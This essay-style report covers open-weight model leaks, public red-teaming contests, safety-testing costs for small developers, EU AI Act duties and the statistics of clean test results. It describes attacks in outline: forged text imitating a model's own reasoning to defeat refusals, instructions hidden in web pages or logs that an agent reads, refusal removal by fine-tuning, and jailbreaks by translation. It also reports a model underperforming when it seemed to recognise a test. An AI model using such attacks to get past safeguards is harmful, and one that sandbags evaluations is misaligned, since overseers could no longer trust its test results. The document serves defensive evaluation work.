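The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a file. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the developer can tell whose copy leaked, which gives customers a reason to be careful. The leaked model, miqu, was old and compressed. The Decoder reported that it still did at least as well in most early user tests as Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time.

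The evidence for two other early leaks is weaker. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to researchers, and Hugging Face hosted the weights for those who got access (*Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*). AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* lists a reported leak on 4chan, dated 17 August 2022, after which users made pornographic fakes of celebrities. That entry rests on a single report, though *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* also names Stable Diffusion as a leaked model. Stability AI released the model to everyone on 22 August (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*).

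Two years later, GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that Meta's largest Llama model had allegedly leaked through Hugging Face and then 4chan the day before its official release, which Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* dates to 23 July 2024. It is unclear who posted the files or how Meta responded.

No confirmed leak of unreleased weights from 2025 or 2026 has come to light, but developers have exposed other material. Shortly before OpenAI released gpt-oss, people noticed pages for the models on accounts whose members included OpenAI staff, according to TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent*. Someone deleted the pages, but a configuration file had already leaked. Such a file describes a model's design, but nobody can run the model without the weights, which OpenAI published on 5 August 2025. In March 2026, a default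 setting in Anthropic's publishing system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that they included drafts about an unreleased model, but mentions no weights.

### What these cases say about testers

None of these leaks has been traced to an outside team hired to test a model for danger. The LLaMA leak comes closest, because Meta said it shared its models with researchers partly so that they could help evaluate them. But Meta was accepting applications from many people, which is very different from contracting with one or two laboratories. A customer's employee leaked miqu. The exposures of 2025 and 2026 came from the developers' own accounts and systems, and could have happened without any outside testing.

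The cases don't give a leak rate, because nobody has published a count of how often developers shared unreleased weights without a leak. Three leaks would be a rate of 10% if there had been 30 such arrangements, but 0.1% if there had been 3,000. Some leaks are also missing from the record, because a government that steals a model has reason to hide the theft, unlike a person who posts one on 4chan for others to find.

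The number of recipients matters a great deal. If each of n recipients independently has a chance p of leaking a copy, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.5% with five recipients and about 63% with a thousand. Real recipients vary in how careful they are, but even if they were equally careful, a leak from a programme as large as Meta's would be weak evidence of the danger of giving weights to five testers.

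Developers also need to compare the risk of leaks from outside testers with the risk from people who already have access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. The argument is about know-how rather than weight files, but it is still a fair objection when a company gives hundreds of its own staff access to the weights and refuses all outsiders.

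The two best-documented leaks, LLaMA and miqu, both involved weights that the developer had given to outsiders. This is a good reason to prefer arrangements that keep the weights on the developer's machines, though two cases are too few to tell how much safer those arrangements are.

### Why a leak can matter when release is planned anyway

If Llama 3.1 405B did leak, the public got it one day early. Defenders had one less day to prepare and Meta lost control of its announcement, but a leak of a closed model would do much more harm. A developer about to publish its weights therefore has less reason than a developer of closed models to refuse testers access to them.

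A leak does more harm if the developer changes the model after sharing it. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly during a 20-day evaluation. Suppose testers receive the weights in the first week and find that the model knows far too much about a toxin, so the developer retrains it on filtered data before release. A copy that leaked in the first week would still have the knowledge. If the late change had only improved the model's refusals, the leak would matter much less. Freezing the weights before sharing them doesn't remove the problem, because a developer that takes the results seriously may have to change the model anyway.

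A leak does the most harm when the tests would have led the developer to cancel the release. As an invented example, suppose that 20 candidate models are too dangerous to publish and that developers withhold every model that fails a test. If tests through an interface catch 12 of the 20, the other eight reach the public. If testers with their own copies catch 18, two are released, and a 1% chance that each withheld model leaks adds an average of 0.18. In this example, giving testers copies results in fewer dangerous models reaching the public as long as the chance of a leak is below one in three.

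The case for giving outsiders copies of the weights is much weaker when the alternative is a good fine-tuning service. If such a service caught 17 of the 20 and leaked nothing, copies would do better only if they leaked less than about 5.6% of the time (one in 18). Nobody knows the real leak rate well enough to rely on that margin.

This calculation also leaves out the copies that testers make. A tester who has trained a model to be as dangerous as possible holds something worse than the release candidate, because an attacker who obtained it would not have to pay for that training. Charnock's team warns of a similar risk from the data and methods testers use to get past safeguards. Even a developer that plans to publish its model should therefore keep these altered copies on its own machines and delete them after the work is finished, although this will make the results harder for others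 to check.

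## Public contests to find flaws

Three groups of experts reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss before release. When the company offered prizes for finding new flaws in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, thousands of people signed up. A contest can pay for a lot of searching with little money because most entrants win nothing. But the organisers decide what entrants look for, and if the model's weights are already public, the findings come too late to change that release.

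### How the rules direct the search

OpenAI held its contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and asked for flaws that nobody had reported before. The rules, *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), allowed each team to submit up to five findings, with the inputs, the model's outputs and a way to reproduce them. Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 for severity, the number of people it could harm, novelty, reproducibility and the insight behind the method. They also graded the clarity of the report. Ten teams would win $50,000 each.

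Suppose one team shows that a known trick makes the model expose sensitive personal data, which could affect millions of people. On the published scales, the finding scores 5 for severity, 5 for breadth, 0 for novelty, 5 for reproducibility and 1 for its simple method. Another team finds an undocumented way to cause moderate harm to a few thousand people and investigates it thoroughly. Its finding scores 2 for severity, 2 for breadth, and 5 each for novelty, reproducibility and method. If the judges weighted the scales equally, the second team would win by 19 points to 16, even though its flaw is less harmful. This scoring is more useful to a company that wants ideas for testing its next model than to a bank deciding whether to use this one.

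From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and Britain's AISI ran a contest in which entrants tried to cause 44 specified failures in AI agents, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. Automated judges made the initial rulings and AISI staff decided appeals (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*). Gray Swan (2025) reports that 161 people shared $171,800 in prizes for breaking the most models, for being first, and for finding harmless requests that models refused. The rules of a later Gray Swan contest gave no extra points for repeating a failure on the same model, which encourages entrants to spread their effort.

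Automated judging made it possible to handle about 1.8 million attempts, but only because the organisers had decided beforehand what would count as a failure. OpenAI's contest could turn up failures nobody had anticipated, so people had to read the reports. OpenAI named seven judges, three of them its own staff, and gave them 16 days to judge. If 600 teams had each submitted five findings, each judge would have had to assess about 27 a day, even with only one judge per finding. A contest on the open model OLMo at the hacker conference DEF CON also used a panel of judges, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

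### What entrants found in gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI announced the $500,000 fund in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) on 5 August 2025, the day it published the weights. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) confirms that the contest began that day and closed to entries on 26 August. Because the weights were already public, the contest's findings could not change the model that entrants were testing.

More than 5,900 people and over 600 teams took part in OpenAI's contest, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from MCML, the research centre of one successful entrant. The figure of 5,900 probably overstates the effort. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) found that only 217 of the 504 registrants in another contest, held in September 2025, had been active.

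Fifteen teams presented their work at a closing workshop. Durner, a participant, singles out an entry by Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. They got past the model's refusals with text that imitated its own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports later tests in which this class of attack succeeded on more than 80% of harmful requests to the gpt-oss models and OpenAI's hosted o4-mini, compared with at most 4% for plain requests and standard jailbreaks. OpenAI cannot patch the copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded, so those copies will remain vulnerable.

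Durner received an honourable mention for work that included evidence that the model underperformed when it appeared to recognise a test. Finding such a flaw before release is especially important, because it could make a developer's other test results too reassuring. He later corrected a chart in another part of his entry, where a wrong baseline had reversed the direction of an effect. The judges had commended the entry with that mistake in it, so a developer should reproduce a contest finding before retraining a model to fix it. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI oversight software, won one of the ten prizes with an entry that compared the model on its own with the model working as an agent.

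The rules excluded methods that retrained the model or altered its weights, which are the attacks that most distinguish open-weight models from hosted ones. Entrants could still examine the weights and activations. Ye and Cui used the activations to show that the model represented their forged text much as it represented its own reasoning. Such findings can help a developer address the cause of a flaw instead of blocking one wording at a time.

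OpenAI had promised to publish a report and an open data set of confirmed findings after the contest. Neither appears to have been published by early December 2026, though several teams had published their own work. It is also unclear whether the findings influenced later models. OpenAI fine-tuned the original gpt-oss models to make its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify content according to a written policy. It could have addressed the findings then, but there is no public evidence that it did.

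OpenAI later used forged reasoning in its own testing. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that discovered the technique during training. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The paper says the discovery was independent and cites the work of Ye's team as concurrent. It gives no reason to credit the contest with GPT-5.6's better defences, though OpenAI may have learned from the contest in other ways.

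Zou and colleagues list forged reasoning, which later worked against gpt-oss, among the common attacks in the Gray Swan contest. The contest ended four months before OpenAI published the model's weights. OpenAI co-sponsored it, and Gray Swan said that co-sponsoring laboratories would get the full attack data. Learning about this class of attack in advance was not enough to protect the model. The later version of the attack may have been different enough to get past a repair, or OpenAI may have had too little time to make one.

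### What 62,000 successes measure

Almost 2,000 people took part in the Gray Swan contest and made about 62,000 successful attacks on 22 models. The organisers paid about $2.77 in prizes for each success. Success rates ranged from 1.47% of chats with a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Entrants broke every model on every type of failure, so the rates can be used to compare how much work it took to break the models under the same rules, but not to separate safe models from unsafe ones.

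The total is a poor measure of how many different flaws the models had. Zou and colleagues found that one attack, with only small changes, worked on 58% of the tasks with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and a third of them with Llama 3.3 70B. Thousands of successes could therefore come from a single weakness. The successes could also differ greatly in importance, because a model that did a student's homework against instructions would count the same as one that helped a 14-year-old buy a gun.

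Some scores reflect the contest's design. The five leading entrants each had exactly 924 unique breaks, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. That number equals 44 failures on each of 21 models, which suggests that the entrants had run out of targets. Instructions hidden in material that an agent read, such as a web page or a log file, succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. An organiser could therefore make the same model look much weaker by including more hidden instructions.

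A success rate can change fourfold depending on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan held a later contest on hidden instructions, with 464 participants and 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes, which is 3.2% of the 271,588 chats in which someone tried an attack, but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks submitted for judging. Neither figure estimates how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use, where attackers usually know less about the agent and its task.

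Participants in that contest also chose which models to attack, and a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. The organisers reduced one source of bias by hiding the models' names and varying the default choice, and most models had a similar number of attackers. Successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. Estimating how many flaws they missed would require other methods.

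The data from such contests can remain useful for years, but not everyone receives all of it. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave AISI and CAISI the full set. They published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen but failed on every closed model. This protected the closed models, which their providers could have repaired, but exposed people who run Qwen. Publishing the attacks can still help those users test their defences, but the organisers should have weighed the fact that copies of Qwen cannot be recalled at least as heavily as the risk to closed models.

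### Who decides what to look for

Jen Weedon, a former head of red-teaming at the games company Niantic, praises OpenAI for inviting outsiders but questions its control over the contest's scope. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025), she notes that the contest paid for new vulnerabilities while giving less attention to familiar harms, such as sexual images of children, misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Entrants also had no clear account of which flaws OpenAI already knew about or whether it had fixed them.

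The organisers wanted thousands of people to attack the model from different angles and find subtle or deeply hidden flaws. They said that "every new issue found can become a reusable test" and that new exploits would inspire stronger defences. Paying for novelty suits this aim, because a company gains little from hundreds of reports of a flaw it already knows. But known flaws also persist in every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. An organiser could answer much of Weedon's criticism by publishing a list of known flaws, saying which it had repaired, and offering a separate prize to anyone who showed that a repair had failed.

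Experiments on the wording of instructions support her concern about scope. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then adapted instructions from five of them, including the Gray Swan and AISI contest. The researchers gave 45 versions of the instructions to an AI attacker and launched 22,500 attacks. Instructions that named either a broad type of harm or a very specific one led to more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined the harm.

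Human contestants may respond differently, and the experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of flaw they revealed. Still, the results suggest that a contest is not a neutral survey of a model's weaknesses. Feffer and colleagues argue that organisers should publish their instructions with their results. OpenAI's rules were public, so readers can at least see that retraining was out of scope and that the contest therefore didn't test it.

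Weedon also asked how OpenAI would decide which findings to act on, and whether they would lead to real changes or only to documentation. Without that information, she wrote, outsiders could not easily distinguish useful safety work from "accountability theater". She published her criticism two days after the contest opened, before OpenAI had any results. The missing report and data set have since strengthened it. A useful report would list the confirmed findings, the action taken on each and the reason for leaving any unfixed, and would omit details of dangerous attacks.

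### Holding the contest before the freeze

OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first vetted applicant who found a single jailbreak that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of the company's questions about biological and chemical dangers. GPT-5 was already in public use, but OpenAI ran it on its own servers and was still strengthening its protections, so it could repair flaws that the contest revealed. The developer of an open-weight model would need to hold its contest before freezing the weights.

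The developer could give entrants access through a hosted interface, without sending them the weights. Companies were willing to do this in the Gray Swan contest, where almost 2,000 people were able to attack models that included several unreleased ones under false names. For an open-weight candidate, the developer should also turn off any outside filters. This would expose contestants to more dangerous answers, but the developer could limit the harm by vetting entrants for the most sensitive topics and using harmless substitute questions wherever possible.

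The developer could also let selected teams study the model's activations and retrain it on the developer's machines, and offer a prize for removing the model's refusals with the least training. The developer would have to keep the winning methods private even after release, because they might work on every downloaded copy.

The schedule also needs time for repairs. OpenAI planned to finish judging more than five weeks after its contest opened, and entries tended to come late. A copy of the rules made before the contest ended lists 5,555 entrants but only 207 submissions, about a third of the final number. To learn about flaws early, a developer should pay bonuses for early reports and judge them as they arrive. It might allow three weeks for the contest, two to confirm the last findings, four for retraining and two for a second round on the repaired model. That adds up to 11 weeks before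 the freeze, and correcting a flaw in the original training data could take much longer.

The second round is necessary because a model can learn to resist particular attacks without losing the underlying weakness. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences against hidden instructions often work this way. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the contest Dziemian's team had studied, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, though the automated grader wrongly counted one attack as a success. This is encouraging evidence of progress, but the attackers had no chance to adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

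Even with fresh attacks, a lower success rate in the second round doesn't prove that the repair worked, because the best entrants may have left after collecting their prizes. Suppose entrants succeed in 40 of every 1,000 attempts in the first round and 10 in the second. To find the cause, the developer could include the original model in the second round and hide which version each person is attacking. If the original still fails in about 40 of every 1,000 attempts and the repaired one in 10, the repair accounts for most of the drop.

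OpenAI could also have used an automated attacker for some of this work. In scenarios from the later Gray Swan contest, GPT-Red found working attacks more often than the human participants had, and a developer can run such a system repeatedly without showing an unreleased model to strangers. But Wallace and colleagues (2026) caution that people may find kinds of attack that it misses. A developer could use automated attacks to find and repair the common flaws first, then spend its prize money on flaws that only people find.

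If a serious flaw survives the second round, the developer has to repair it again or withhold the weights. By then, some entrants will know a working attack that they could use on their own copies as soon as the developer publishes the weights.

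## Testing on a small developer's budget

OpenAI's $500,000 prize fund for finding flaws in gpt-oss-20b would have paid for most of the training of some smaller models. *EngGPT2* (2026) estimates that training its open model cost about €500,000, for 250,000 hours of computing at €2 an hour. University groups, nonprofits and volunteer projects can't test a model the way OpenAI does. Their models are usually less capable and may not need such testing, but the developers have to run some tests to find out.

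### What small developers have tested

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its Olmo models together with the training data and code. *Olmo 3* (2025) estimates that training took 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Experiments and data generation took far more computing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counts about 13.2 million chip-hours for the whole project, on several kinds of chip. The final runs used 1.49 million of those hours.

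Ai2 ran the safety tests it had used for earlier models, added four that other developers often use, and published the results beside those of rival models. These tests covered only the final model, but Ai2 also published versions from different stages of training, so outsiders could test those too. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared twelve versions of the 7-billion-weight model. On a test called AILuminate, the chat version gave unsafe answers 4.8% of the time after its first stage of fine-tuning and 9.8% of the time in its final form, so a team that tested only the earlier stage would have reported about half the final rate.

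The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL tested their Apertus 1.5 models, released in October 2026, more aggressively. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team removed the refusals from a copy of each release candidate and gave outside evaluators access to these copies. The security company Orange Cyberdefense tested them on hacking, and Spiez Lab, part of the Swiss civil protection office, tested them on helping with chemical and other weapons. A single serious finding could have blocked the release. The copies wrote realistic-looking weapons recipes, but none that the team examined was complete enough to follow or went beyond what is on the web.

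The team simulated an attacker who works at home and only asks the model questions. It left out the making of biological weapons because it judged that this needs specialised equipment. Removing refusals also reveals only the knowledge a model already contains, so these tests are weaker evidence than OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss. Xu and colleagues say the models' limited ability is the main defence against misuse. The smaller model complied with 1.3% of plain harmful requests but 31.5% of those using human-written jailbreaks.

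EleutherAI, a nonprofit that began as a group of volunteers, tested resistance to retraining in its Deep Ignorance study with Britain's AISI.

Few small developers could get the resources behind Apertus, which had more than 100 contributors and an allocation of 9 million chip-hours on a public supercomputer. Even established groups can lose capacity quickly. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that the head of the Olmo project left Ai2 for Microsoft, and that Ai2's main funder now prefers applied work to new foundation models. Ai2 was still publishing open models when it announced a release on 30 November 2026.

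### Hackers against OLMo

In August 2024, Ai2 let visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas attack an early OLMo model and WildGuard, a separate filter for harmful requests and answers. Fortune (2024) reported that the organisers also wanted to develop a way to report flaws in AI models, like the one software companies have used for decades. They had three months to prepare and $10,000 for prizes. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400.

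To win money, participants had to show that the model did not perform as claimed in its model card, the document that describes its abilities and limitations. Ai2 had deliberately made the card too ambitious. For example, CSET reports that the card said the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Participants typed prompts into a web page or ran automated tests, then sent the results and a written argument to the judges through Bugcrowd, a platform where companies pay for reports of security flaws. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts.

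The judges came from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. They asked whether a flaw was important, whether it contradicted the model card and whether the evidence supported it. They made the quickest checks first and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because the participant had shown a single bad answer and not a pattern. During the first day they began to pay $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic flaw. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks by the end of the day. One security engineer who had earned some of the $50 payments was frustrated by the change, but learned to document patterns and earned $2,350 in total.

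A CSET researcher won the prize for the best single report by showing that OLMo gave legal advice and described laws that did not exist. The judges had asked for 20 examples instead of the original eight. Ai2 then added a warning to the model card. According to McGregor and colleagues, other Ai2 documentation already ruled out legal advice, but the participants had not seen it.

While reading the reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had made the filter more permissive than intended. The system should have blocked any request that WildGuard detected as harmful, but it passed these requests back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse. Many participants had therefore been exploiting a configuration mistake that a small team could have found in an afternoon before the event.

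The event led directly to changes in the documentation, and McGregor and colleagues expected the reports to improve the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard too. A better model card helps a law firm decide whether to use the model, but neither the card nor a better filter hinders someone who has the weights and wants to misuse them.

The judges also lacked the skills to assess some attacks. CSET's researcher had earned a first bounty with a jailbreak that switched between languages, but on the second day the judges accepted only reports in English because they had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. This gap is serious, since *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that attacks on a later model, Olmo 3.1 32B, succeeded 0.2% of the time in English and 13.7% in translation. A university with speakers of many languages can test for this more easily than for most other flaws. The Apertus team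 tested in five languages and found fewer refusals in Serbian.

### A minimum plan and its price

Suppose a small team is about to release a model with 8 billion weights. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a study of small models that write code, a fine-tuning run took about an hour on average and a benchmark about eight minutes, each on eight H100 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, somewhat above Ai2's figure, a fine-tuning run costs 8 × 1 × $3 = $24 and a benchmark 8 × (8 ÷ 60) × $3 = $3.20. For staff time, Ai2's job advertisement *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* offers $159,650 a year, or about $3,070 a week before benefits.

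| Step | Computing | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the model with four open models on two tests of dangerous knowledge | 5 × 2 × $3.20 = $32 | 1 week: $3,070 | $3,102 |
| Run ten free test suites on three versions, with a second model to grade the answers | 10 × 3 × $3.20 × 2 = $192 | 1 week: $3,070 | $3,262 |
| Run one fine-tuning attack with 40 combinations of settings, testing each result twice | 40 × ($24 + $6.40) = $1,216 | 2 weeks: $6,140 | $7,356 |
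| Hire specialists, if the results call for it | Little | 2 people × 20 days × $1,200 = $48,000 | $48,000 |

The specialists' daily rate and the number of weeks are assumptions. The first three steps cost $13,720, about 0.5% of Ai2's estimated cost of training Olmo 3. Staff account for nine-tenths of the testing cost, so even if safety tests took three times as much computing as the code tests did, the total would rise by less than $3,000.

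The comparison comes first because it costs very little and can show that a release would add almost nothing. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the larger Apertus 1.5 model scored 56.7%, while Meta's Llama 3.3, released almost two years earlier, scored 57.1%. The team should strip the refusals from every model it compares, though for many of them people have already published stripped copies. It should also set a fixed limit so that a series of small increases doesn't go unnoticed.

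Free test suites mostly protect people who will run the model unaltered. The suites should include harmless requests, because safety training can make a model refuse too much. On a set of requests that look harmful but are mostly harmless, the smaller Apertus model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5% over the later stages of training.

The fine-tuning attack costs more but comes closest to what a capable attacker would do. The 40 settings match the number that *TamperBench* tried for each attack. Running all nine of its attacks would take 360 runs and cost $10,944 in computing. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) applies the usual rule that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. By that rule, one attack on a 70-billion-weight model would cost about $10,600, nearly nine times as much as on the smaller model.

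The team should pay for specialists only if the altered model clearly beats existing open models on dangerous knowledge or exceeds the limit the team set beforehand. Most small models will do neither. If a model does either, the team has to find the money, get help or keep the weights private.

### Who has duties under EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, unless they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence.

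Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. An open licence does not exempt them from these duties. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

Few small developers can afford to cross the threshold of 10^25 training operations. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* assumes that an Nvidia A100 chip costs $1.50 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed. At that rate, 10^25 operations cost about $34 million. Training EngGPT2 took 5.7 × 10^22 operations, about 1/175 of the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model trained with less than about 10^23 operations usually doesn't count as general-purpose.

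Apertus is much closer to the threshold. Its larger model has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, 15 trillion for the first version and 2 trillion more for version 1.5. By the same rule of six operations per weight per token, its training took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 7.1 × 10^24, operations, roughly 70% of the threshold. A somewhat larger successor would cross it, whether or not it was dangerous.

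The threshold works least well for teams that fine-tune a model they did not train. Under the guidelines, they generally become the provider of the altered model only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a third would cost tens of millions of dollars. A team that spends $1,000 making such a model more dangerous therefore has no duty to evaluate the result. The original developer does have duties and should have tested for this kind of retraining, but it may be outside Europe or may have tested poorly.

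### How much testing is proportionate

Even where the law requires tests, regulators can't demand unlimited ones. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this limit to AI in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Many of them work at the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, though they write in a personal capacity. A required test must be suitable, meaning it gives meaningful information about the risk; necessary, meaning no less burdensome test would do as well; and balanced, meaning its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

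They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. For hacking, a regulator could start with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model which code contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. If the model succeeds, the regulator could require BountyBench, which is more realistic, or CyberGym, which covers more vulnerabilities at greater cost. The minimum plan for small developers also starts with cheap tests and adds expensive ones only if the first results are unclear or worrying.

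Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden against the provider's size and capacity, but also consider how far the provider caused its own constraints. A developer that spends its whole budget on training could not easily claim that it can't afford tests. They also list open-source availability among the early signs of risk, so a small open developer may deserve leniency because of its size but extra scrutiny because it releases its model openly. They acknowledge that there is not yet a sound method for deciding when two tests are equally informative, which leaves regulators with considerable discretion.

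There is a good case against imposing heavy duties on small developers. A $48,000 review would use a large share of a budget like EngGPT2's, and for most such models it would find nothing that stronger open models don't already offer. Developers might respond by keeping their weights private or not building models at all. Researchers would then lose models like Olmo, whose published training stages let outsiders see where safety got worse.

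But small budgets buy more capability every year. The 8-billion-weight Apertus 1.5 scored 53.5% on WMDP, less than four points below a Llama model with nearly nine times as many weights. Small teams can also start from much stronger models. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 adapted to Wolof, a West African language. The developers ran four safety tests on the original and adapted models. After adaptation, the 8-billion-weight version's score for refusing harmful requests rose from 0.19 to 0.50, but its score for recognising implicit hate speech fell from 0.64 to 0.51. A less careful team could adapt a model as powerful as Kimi K3 and publish it without testing it.

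Testing duties should therefore depend on what the altered model can do, not on how much its latest developer spent. Under a reasonable rule, anyone who publishes a model near the open frontier, including a fine-tuned one, would report the results of the comparison and the fine-tuning attack. Running both would cost about $10,500 for a small model. Developers of models well behind the frontier could stop after the comparison.

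### Sharing the work

Small developers could also share a testing service. Most of the plan's cost is staff time, and much of that goes into setting up tests that a service could reuse. If reuse reduced the work from four weeks per model to one, the staff cost would fall from $12,280 to $3,070. A service could also keep on hand the biologists and hacking specialists that a university group would need only occasionally. Switzerland already has something close to this, since a federal laboratory with expertise in dangerous weapons tested Apertus before its release.

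A shared testing service has disadvantages. If every developer used it, they would all miss the same flaws, and designers would learn to build safeguards that pass its tests. A queue could delay releases, and developers might treat a pass as proof of safety. The service would also hold many unreleased models, and a leak would be most serious for the models that most need specialist review.

Developers can run the comparison and the free suites themselves, and doing so teaches them more about their models. A shared service would be most useful for fine-tuning attacks and specialist review. It should charge small developers little or nothing, change some of its attacks regularly and publish the main results. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI are well placed to run one, because they have the staff and have tested open models after release. But if the service is voluntary, the careless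 teams whose models most need testing are the least likely to use it. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face could help by showing on each model's page whether anyone has tested an altered copy.

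## What a clean test result proves

Testers who find nothing dangerous in a model have shown only that their attempts failed. How much that proves depends on how many attempts they made and how closely those attempts resemble what attackers will do after release. The strength of the evidence is easiest to calculate when the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

### The rule of three

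If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean run became unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent attempts to make a model misbehave all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate of such attempts is below about 3/n. Drug regulators require this "rule of three" for side effects that no trial participant suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which traces the rule to the medical literature of 1975.

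After 10,000 clean tries, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If people then make 100 million tries on their own copies, that rate would allow up to about 30,000 successes. The true number may be zero, but the test was too small to show it. Lowering the bound to one success in 100 million tries would require 300 million clean tries.

Tests of capability are often far smaller. Even if the 41 browser-hacking tasks that Kimi K3 failed were a random sample, K3 could still succeed at about 7% of all such tasks.

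*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that "zero events" also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked. In AI tests, another model often grades the answers. If it detects only 80% of the dangerous ones, 10,000 tries count as only 8,000, and the bound rises to 0.0375%. Repetition can weaken the result much more. Testers who send the same 100 prompts 100 times each have made 10,000 tries but tested only 100 prompts. If each prompt either always or never gets a dangerous answer, the bound on the share of prompts that do is 3%.

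### Attackers do not try at random

The rule of three is better for estimating the risk of accidents than the risk of attacks. A bank can use it to estimate how often its chatbot will give ordinary customers a harmful answer, if the test questions resemble the ones customers ask. But attackers look for the inputs most likely to work and tell others when they find one.

For example, a certain disguise might appear in one of every 10 million prompts that testers generate. Testers who try 10,000 prompts have a 0.1% chance of finding it. If someone finds it later and posts it on a forum, 100,000 people can copy it and succeed nearly every time. That is more than three times the bound of 30,000 successes in 100 million tries.

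Attackers also learn from their failures, for example by rewriting a prompt after each refusal. Software testers have studied much the same kind of search in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. A "greybox" fuzzer observes which parts of the program each input reaches and uses that to choose later inputs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the chance of discovering a particular error rises during such a search. Standard estimates assume a constant chance, so they substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who relies on them may stop a search that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

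### Forecasting failures the test was too small to show

Testers can learn more from a clean result if they measure how close each prompt came to producing a harmful output. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on a later try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, then examined how the highest probability grew with the number of prompts.

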